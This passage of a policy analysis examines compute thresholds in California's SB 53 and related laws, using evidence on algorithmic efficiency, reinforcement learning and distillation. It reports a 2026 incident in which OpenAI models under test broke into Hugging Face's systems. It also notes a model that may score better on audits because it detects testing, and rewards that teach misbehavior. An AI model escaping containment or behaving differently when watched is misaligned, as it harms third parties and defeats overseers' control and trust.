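Even so, sixfold gains would not by themselves make Kaplan's forecast come true. Suppose two companies both start with runs of 10^26 operations and always have the same algorithms, but only one enlarges its runs, fivefold each year. After a year, the other is nearly six months behind. To stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations, a developer needs better algorithms than its rivals, or rivals whose runs aren't growing much. There is some public evidence for the second possibility, since no known run has exceeded Grok 4's total, but little is public about 2026.

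### Reinforcement learning

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect any later gains in the model's capabilities. Kaplan showed how large those gains can be by comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below are from 机器之心. A lower loss is better.

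| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is much larger.

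This comparison concerns loss, and OpenAI has not published o3's total training compute. But o1's compute can be estimated and compared with the threshold. Its loss matches GPT-4o's, which suggests that OpenAI built it on the same base model. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and assumes that the extra training for early reasoning models added between 1% and 30%. The next table lists that range and the earlier compute estimates alongside the public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

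| Model | Released | Estimated operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 | 142.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

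On these figures, o1 had already scored higher than Grok 3 when Grok 3 became the first known release above 10^26 operations, although o1 used perhaps an eighth as much training compute. The margins of error for o1 and Grok 3 overlap slightly, but those for o1 and GPT-4.5 do not. Grok 4 passed o1 in July 2025, but it did not pass OpenAI's o3-pro, which had scored 148.8 a month earlier.

Epoch AI also finds that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In a late-2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 speed-up to OpenAI's models and finds a similar one in Anthropic's models only in late 2025. That makes nostalgebraist suspect that Anthropic's recent acceleration came from the same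 reasoning-focused training, a year later. Others attribute it to AI agents helping with the research, and the timing fits either explanation.

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so a developer that keeps adding more of it to a base model will eventually pass 10^26. The law gives developers no reason to prefer pretraining or reinforcement learning, because an operation counts the same in both. This avoids one problem Kaplan sees with a limit on pretraining loss, that developers would respond by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. He considers reinforcement learning the riskier kind of training. Anthropic uses thousands of separate training tasks for it, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach the model to misbehave.

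### Why GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a company choosing a smaller training run for its next leading model. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 account, OpenAI had found that it could gain more by using computation for reasoning-focused post-training than for more pre-training. It could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training on that scale needs suitable tasks and many preliminary experiments, which take time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. It therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

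The resulting model scored 150.0 on ECI, almost 13 points above GPT-4.5, which had come out less than six months earlier. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Epoch treated the reduction in GPT-5's training computation as temporary, because OpenAI would have good reason to increase both pre-training and post-training again once it had more chips and had learned to do post-training at larger scale. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the period of smaller training runs has lasted longer than Epoch's account implied, at least at one company. The two cases differ, though, because GPT-5 took less computation than its predecessor and may still have crossed 10^26, whereas Anthropic's statement gives an upper limit for most of its 2026 models and no comparison with earlier ones.

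### Help from larger models, and longer answers

Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold. A large "teacher" model writes text or scores possible next words, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate it. The student gains some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation.

At the standard estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher with a trillion active parameters would need about 10^25 operations to generate 5 trillion tokens. Training a student with 200 billion parameters on those tokens would take another 6 × 10^24. Generating the text and training the student would therefore take 1.6 × 10^25 operations in total, while training the teacher may have taken 3 × 10^26 or more. The developer can use the same teacher for any number of students.

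Nesov suspects that Anthropic did something similar, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5, a larger system. If he is right, some of the Claude models below 10^26 operations depended on a training run above it, and a company that never crossed the threshold might have struggled to produce them. The disclosure would then be weaker evidence that smaller developers can achieve frontier capability, though a student model can still be dangerous however much compute its teacher required.

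The last cause is computation that a model uses after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning teaches them to use these steps well. For a model with 500 billion active parameters, each token takes about 10^12 operations, so a 500-token answer takes 5 × 10^14. If the model first writes 64,000 tokens of reasoning, the limit Epoch lists for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the answer takes about 130 times as many operations. A billion such answers would use more than 6 × 10^25 operations, none of which would count toward SB 53's threshold.

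A developer can therefore get a higher score from a finished model by letting it think longer, which means the model's capability isn't fixed when training ends. These gains overlap with those from reinforcement learning, because a model that hasn't learned to reason well benefits much less from longer thinking. No one has published how much each cause contributed to the 2026 Claude models.

### Does compute still work as a proxy?

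In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number would fail to identify the dangerous models. She cited, among other evidence, small models that kept overtaking much larger ones. Epoch's scores from that period clearly show the same trend. Llama 3-8B, released in April 2024, scored 116.6, while Falcon-180B, released seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters, scored 111.3. Parameter count isn't the same as training compute, though, and a small model can make up part of the difference by training on more tokens.

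Heim and Koessler, writing in the same year, defended compute only as a first filter, with capability tests to follow.

The evidence since then supports Hooker on fixed thresholds, which can stop separating the leading models from the rest within a year. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models on Epoch's list, scored 139.8 in August 2025, about the same as Grok 3, which had crossed 10^26 six months earlier.

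Within a single generation, training compute still predicts fairly well which models are more capable. GPT-5 scored 150.0, the smaller GPT-5 mini 144.2 and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, 139.8. At any given time, a developer that uses the same methods with much more computation should expect a better model. Heim and Koessler relied on this relationship, and it still holds. But the capability that developers can get from a given number of operations has changed, and neither the executive order nor SB 53 had any automatic way to adjust for that.

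Their idea of using the threshold as a filter is harder to defend, because a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets the follow-up tests. In its 2025 endorsement of SB 53, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote, Anthropic called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. A year later, it reported that some of its own frontier models had been below the threshold. It had been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, so it is unlikely to have kept its models small to avoid regulation.

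SB 53 partly addresses the problem of capable models trained below the threshold. If even one Claude model has crossed 10^26 operations, Anthropic needs a safety framework, though it can leave a better model that stayed below the threshold out of its reports.

All this evidence is about capability, but Hooker's claim was about risk. The two are closely linked for misuse, since a model that can't help design a weapon is no use to someone who wants one. For misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, more capable models of the same generation may even be less risky. Kaplan published the results of automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which a higher score means more misaligned behavior. The scores fell as the base models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He called this preliminary. Four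 models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was the most likely to notice that it was being tested. A larger model could also do more harm when it misbehaves, even if it does so less often.

Pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki proposed, reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. But like that count, it has no stable relationship with what a finished model can do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then, while improvement in their capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

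Heim and Koessler's argument about timing has held up best. The planned number of operations is still one of the few things a government can ask for if it wants notice of a training run before it starts.

### Computation for research as a whole

Kaplan wrote that computation may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Those experiments produce most of the better algorithms that let a company train a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic's disclosure does not mean that computation has become less important to AI companies.

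Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the computation alone makes progress about 37% faster, and doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI's contribution to research caused 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computation, since their extra ideas would otherwise have to wait for it. When he accounts for this, AI's share falls below half and computation explains much of the acceleration. The exponents are assumptions, though he argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on them.

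A threshold for single training runs doesn't limit a company's total computation. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's research and training budget for 2024 could have bought about 3.6 × 10^27 operations, enough for 72 runs of 5 × 10^25 operations each, all below the threshold. Tadepalli concludes that his result favors rules that restrict the computation a company uses for research. Such rules would apply even to a company that never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

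## How the threshold can be revised

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations can change only if the California legislature passes a new law. Some earlier rules and bills let officials reset the number, and the threshold in a January 2025 federal export rule would have risen automatically. The need for legislation began to matter in the summer of 2026, when an incident at OpenAI fell outside SB 53 and both the company and the governor called for changes to the law.

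### Resetting and recommending

The 2023 executive order allowed the quickest changes. The Secretary of Commerce could replace the 10^26 figure but never did in the nearly 15 months the order lasted. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to set the threshold every year from 2027. The bill's final version gave that task to California's Government Operations Agency and a new Board of Frontier Models, instead of the separate division planned earlier.

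An early version of SB 53 contained a similar power, letting the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a way to keep up with the technology. The legislature had removed the power by September 2025, and the committee lists the removal among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

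The first review is due by 1 January 2027. According to the law's final text (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), the department should aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development. It must also take account of federal and international thresholds, and prefer simple definitions that a company can apply before training starts and outsiders can check.

These instructions conflict. A count of operations is simple, and a company knows it in advance, though outsiders can check it only roughly. But Anthropic's disclosure means a threshold of 10^26 no longer covers every model at the frontier. A capability test would cover frontier models better but would meet most of the other instructions less well.

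Acting on the review will also take time. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and a faster change generally needs a two-thirds vote or a special route such as the state budget. If the legislature acted on the department's first report during 2027, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a threshold chosen to cover a particular level of capability in January 2027 would be about six times too high when it took effect.

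An agency isn't always faster than a legislature. Commerce proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 and still hadn't finished it when Trump revoked the executive order four months later. An agency that can reset a threshold can also extend a law to companies the legislature meant to leave alone, which gives businesses a fair reason to prefer that the agency only recommend changes. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, but it can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which lets it address one dangerous model without extending the law to dozens of others.

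*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, advised lawmakers to plan for replacing the threshold's metric as well as its value. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal think tank's comments on the group's draft, agreed that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. It still defended them, because governments use imperfect thresholds in every other field and because thresholds help keep rules narrow and proportionate.

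### A threshold that moves by itself

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which Commerce issued in January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of AI model weights. A company would have needed a license to send the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations to most other countries. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which export controls can therefore do little to contain.

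The rule extended this reasoning to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen once open-weight models passed 10^26 operations. The exemption had no effect in January 2025, because the largest well-documented open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If someone had later published the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would probably have become exempt.

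This threshold could only move up. A closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have stayed exempt however capable it was, so linking the threshold to downloadable models did not account for rising algorithmic efficiency. The link also suits export control better than safety reporting, because a stronger model available for download makes a weaker one less useful to steal, but the weaker one can still malfunction.

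Most of the rule's requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the link to open-weight models was never tested.

SB 1047's first draft had an automatic adjustment in the opposite direction, because its performance test would have covered smaller models as algorithms improved. Both directions have a sound rationale. If the aim is to cover only the largest runs, the number has to rise as they grow, by about fivefold a year on Epoch's estimate. If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. Starting from 10^26:

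| Years later | Number that keeps pace with the largest runs | Number that covers the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years the two numbers differ by a factor of 900, so legislators have to decide what the threshold is for before they can decide whether to raise or lower it.

The falling threshold would soon cover models that developers with ordinary budgets can afford to train. At Clark's 2024 prices, 2.8 × 10^24 operations cost about $2 million. The rising threshold keeps the list of covered models short. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. To apply such a rule, though, a regulator must know the size of the largest run,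 which developers mostly keep secret.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's law, as did similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later.

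GPT-4.5 very probably crossed 10^26 operations, which would make OpenAI a developer covered by SB 53. But a developer has to report only a "critical safety incident" that involves one of its frontier models. The Hugging Face incident could have fallen outside this requirement because the models were below the compute threshold, because what they did was not a critical safety incident, or both.

The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

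| Kind of incident | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury | The target was another company's systems, and no one is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the models, but without any known injury |
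| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, but it needs deception, and it excludes tests designed to elicit such behavior |

The first three clearly don't fit. The fourth is arguable, because escaping from a test environment is a way of getting around controls. Whether it applied would depend on how the models escaped and what the test was for.

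*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase could mean training compute, but it more likely means the seriousness of the incident. Nine days after the article, Newsom ordered a review of the law and asked for a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover the recent cases. He would have had little reason to ask for that if the old definition already covered them.

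The definition was therefore enough to exclude the incident, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made it reportable. The compute threshold may have excluded it as well, but OpenAI has not published training totals for the two models. If either was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even a definition that covered the incident would not have required a report about that model, because SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

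An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered the break-in. The September 2025 amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The injury requirement is the main reason a loss of control alone didn't count as an incident.

### What Wiener, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, responded that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill defined an incident more broadly. It included a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The break-in might well have qualified. But SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold plus a cost test, so, like SB 53, it would not have applied if the models were too small.

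OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Because the definition includes conduct that could do this, developers would have to watch for it before anyone is harmed. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

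These proposals address the weakness that the incident exposed but leave the compute threshold unchanged. A rule for "frontier models" in training would still apply only to models above 10^26 operations. The rule would also need to specify when a model in training becomes a frontier model. A run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is below the threshold for its first half, and a model can be dangerous before the run ends. SB 53 already treats a company as a frontier developer from the start of such a run, and the legislature could treat the model the same way.

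In June, before the break-in, Anthropic had proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, which would cover many more of its own models. The proposal was probably general advice on frontier AI laws rather than a request to amend SB 53, since Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to ask for changes to that law.

The two companies' proposals would work better together. Lowering the number alone would give California jurisdiction over more models, but the state would still not learn of most break-ins. If it only broadened the definition, it would learn of break-ins by models above 10^26 operations but perhaps not of those by equally capable models below that threshold.

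### California's November recommendations

Newsom ordered the review on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Besides the definition of incidents, the review covers whether to place independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, have verifiers check companies' safety reports, and require a "kill switch" for frontier models.

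The order did not specifically ask whether the compute threshold should change, though its list of topics was only a minimum. Two of its proposals depend on the threshold in different ways. Verifiers placed inside a large frontier developer could look at all its work once a single model had brought the company under the law. A kill switch for "frontier models" would, under SB 53's definition, apply only to models above 10^26 operations, so a more capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be required to have one. An outdated threshold would do more harm under these proposals than under SB 53, because they would require physical safeguards, while SB 53 mostly requires paperwork.

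The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The main recommendations, as the Governor of California summarizes them, do not include a new compute threshold. They focus on what companies must do:

- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and release.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
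- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

The announcement applies the baseline standards to "all AI developers". Taken literally, that would make the threshold unnecessary for those standards, but it would also cover a student who trains a small model at home. A bill would probably have to exempt small developers, which would require some measure of size or capability. The announcement also calls for independent oversight of "powerful" models, a term that also needs a definition.

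The shutdown power depends less on a compute threshold. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes it as letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of systems they consider dangerous. Officials would judge the system itself, whatever its training compute. But they would first need to know about the danger, so they would still rely on company reports, and another rule would have to determine which companies must report.

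*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 published the week before, treated which companies to cover as an open question. It predicted that California's early choices would shape for years how the state manages AI risks.

### Lowering the number to 10^25

A tenfold cut sounds large, but it offsets little progress if algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year:

years offset = ln(10) ÷ ln(6) = 2.30 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.3

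The result depends heavily on the rate. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower one, a doubling every 16 months. Reason Foundation, the libertarian think tank that published it, broadly supports the law's limited scope.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Progress that a tenfold cut offsets |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 4.4 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.1 years |
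| Sixfold a year | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold a year | 1.0 year |

Reason Foundation concludes that even its slow rate would require the legislature to update the law repeatedly. It warns that an unchanged threshold will exclude new models that are as powerful as the covered ones, while still covering older, inefficient models.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations in mid-January 2027 would cover about the same level of capability as 10^26 did when Newsom signed SB 53. If the change took effect in January 2028 instead, the threshold would have to be about 1.7 × 10^24. These figures assume that efficiency gains apply equally to runs of every size, which is doubtful. They also assume that the goal is to cover a fixed level of capability. If the legislature wants to cover only the best models of the day, 10^25 may last longer, because those models may keep using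 more operations than that.

The main objection to a lower number is that it covers many more models. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models above 10^25 operations, while only three or four were known to have passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. Many of the models above 10^25 will be far from the frontier. GPT-4 would probably count, even though models that cost much less to train now outperform it. The state would receive reports on ordinary products, and its staff might take longer to notice the important reports.

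A lower threshold would burden some smaller firms. Clark estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, which would now be around $3.5 million if prices have fallen at their usual rate. If California simply replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in SB 53, start-ups with budgets of that size would fall into the law's lighter tier. Its duties are modest, but a company with 20 employees may have no lawyer to handle them and might train a smaller model to avoid them.

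Anthropic's proposal largely avoids this problem because its lower threshold applies only to large developers. It would cover a company with $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but not a start-up with the same model. Large developers would have to report on more of their models, including some small and cheap ones, but they can manage the extra work. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to take a company only about 330 hours a year. Many of these companies also sell in Europe, where they already have to know whether a model exceeds 10^25 operations.

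A lower threshold for large developers is worth adopting as a temporary fix, provided there is a quicker way to update it. Otherwise, the legislature would face the same problem in a year or two.

### Testing capability or regulating the company

A capability test would cover a capable model trained efficiently and leave out a large but mediocre one. SB 1047's version was hard to apply, but combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index have since made it easier to compare finished models. A law could cover any model that scores above a set level or within a set number of points of the leading model.

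But a benchmark score comes too late to give notice of a training run. It also depends on how much time the model has to reason and whether it performs as well as it can, which is less certain now that some models can detect that they are being tested. Someone also has to choose the benchmarks and replace them as they become outdated. A capability test therefore works better as an addition to the compute threshold than as a substitute. The threshold would give early notice of the largest runs, and a test before release would catch capable models trained with less compute.

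The other option is to attach the rules to the company. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, takes this approach further than SB 53 does. It lists six measures of a company's scale:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
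- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training with more than 10^26 operations, or another number that a new commission could set
- more than 500 employees working on AI

Training compute is thus only one of several signs of scale. A company would also have to control a system above a capability threshold that the commission would define, according to a summary by California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The initiative would also give an agency the power to reset the numbers.

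Spending on research is probably the most useful of the six measures. It doesn't depend on how a company divides its computation between runs, so a developer can't avoid it by training many models below 10^26 operations. A company also knows its research budget before it trains a model, which meets one of the requirements for SB 53's yearly review. Revenue is a worse measure, because a laboratory can spend billions of dollars from investors before it sells much.

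Tests based on company size can miss small firms with powerful models, as the governor's working group warned. That risk grows as training gets cheaper, since a small firm can now match what only a very large one could do a year or two earlier. These tests also cover harmless work at large firms unless the law limits the duties to their more capable models.

California could partly address this by restoring wording from the July 2025 version of SB 53, which also covered a large developer's smaller foundation models. That would cover every Claude model if even one had crossed the threshold, without extending the law to any start-ups. It would not cover a company that stays at the frontier without ever training above 10^26 operations, which Kaplan thinks may become possible. Covering that company would require a test based on spending or capability that applies regardless of the size of any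 single run.

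## Why some thresholds survived politically and others did not

Two federal rules that used 10^26 are gone and SB 1047 never became law, but SB 53 is in force, and New York and Illinois have copied its definition of a frontier model. Neither President Trump, who ended one of the federal rules, nor Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, objected that 10^26 was too low. Trump didn't mention the number, and Newsom objected that the bill left smaller models out.

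### The revocation of the 2023 order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and four weeks before xAI released Grok 3. He did so in an order that canceled 78 actions of the previous administration (Federal Register, 2025). The AI order was item (ggg), between an order on COVID vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The stated reasons concerned diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, not AI or computing power.

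The administration gave its AI-specific reasons three days later in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). The administration accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development and of burdening companies, but again did not mention the threshold. The complaint about burdens presumably refers to the reporting duties, since little else in the order bound private companies. But Commerce had estimated that reporting would take each company roughly 330 hours a year, so the burden alone is not a convincing reason.

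The objection in principle to federal oversight was probably more important. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, an article supporting the revocation, cites the sharing of safety tests under the Defense Production Act as its example of government control. Trump left Biden's order on building AI data centers in place until July 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, so he seems to have objected to federal oversight of developers rather than to every federal role in AI.

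A second order, on 23 January, directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered US dominance in AI. After that, Commerce was unlikely to finish its reporting rule.

Trump would probably have revoked the order even if it had set a different threshold. At 10^27 operations, the order would have covered no known model, but he would have had the same reasons to revoke it.

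### Newsom's case against SB 1047

Newsom (2024) centered his *SB 1047 Veto Message* on the threshold. He asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even for routine work, regardless of whether it was used to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data.

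Newsom's point about smaller models has held up fairly well as a claim about AI. Biological models are the clearest case, and SB 1047 had no equivalent of the federal order's 10^23 threshold for them. General-purpose models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have also reached the frontier, as Anthropic's disclosure shows. But those models came from a company rich enough to train much larger ones, so they are not quite the danger Newsom described.

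This objection is much weaker as a reason for a veto. If a bill misses dangerous models below its threshold, the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold or add a capability test, and SB 1047 had contained such a test until June 2024. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed, pointing out that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz suspected that the real reasons for the veto were worry about the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions.

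Mowshowitz also quoted others who found Newsom's explanation for the veto hard to believe. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers low for start-ups. Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto, observed that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any point that the bill didn't go far enough, or signed it and extended it later. Dean Ball, a policy writer, was the one person Mowshowitz found who took at least some of Newsom's words as sincere. But Ball feared that the alternative, rules based on use, would require endless paperwork from every organization that used AI.

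A better version of Newsom's argument than the one his critics attacked is that a strict law with a large gap can do harm if legislators then treat the problem as solved and never close the gap. The danger is greater with a law meant to prevent catastrophes than with one meant to gather information. But this argument still doesn't explain why he preferred no law to a partial one. Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, according to Legal Dive.

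Newsom's later actions suggest that the threshold was not his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings, and that he sought advice from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who ran an AI start-up and had vocally opposed SB 1047. But the expert group he set up endorsed training compute as a first filter, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26-operation threshold. SB 53 does not regulate by use and, like SB 1047, leaves out smaller models.

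### What had changed by the time of SB 53

The duties had changed most. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what Wiener gave up, including the yearly outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The state also lost the power to penalize a developer for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The remaining duties were close to what the leading companies said they already did.

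Those companies still disagreed about the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed it. Some critics thought the paperwork could slow innovation, and others thought the legislature had conceded too much. The San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the result as a trade of safety and liability provisions for speed.

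The high threshold helped supporters argue that the bill would not affect ordinary start-ups. That argument is useful in California, which has many small AI companies that can say a rule would drive them out. But it did not save SB 1047, which had the same threshold and a $100 million cost test. Opponents still warned that SB 1047 would harm small firms. In 2025 the revenue test made the argument more convincing.

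Federal inaction gave Newsom another reason to sign SB 53. In his signing statement he called the bill a blueprint for other states, especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework. Biden's order was still in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but by September 2025 it had been revoked for eight months.

### New York and Illinois adopt the definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The June version was stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some distilled models.

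Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law the following March. The changes repealed the original article and replaced it with a disclosure law that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

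The $100 million cost test and the coverage of distilled models were therefore part of the earlier version but are not in the law that takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a "large developer" under the original had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The present law uses revenue instead. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $150 million on frontier models would have had the full duties under the original but has only the lighter ones now.

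Removing distilled models from the definition matters more for the threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version leaves them out. The original text could have covered a small model that learned from one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Now New York, like California, counts only the small model's own training.

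Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. He told reporters that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The table compares the three laws; for Illinois, it uses the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

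| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | Same | Same |
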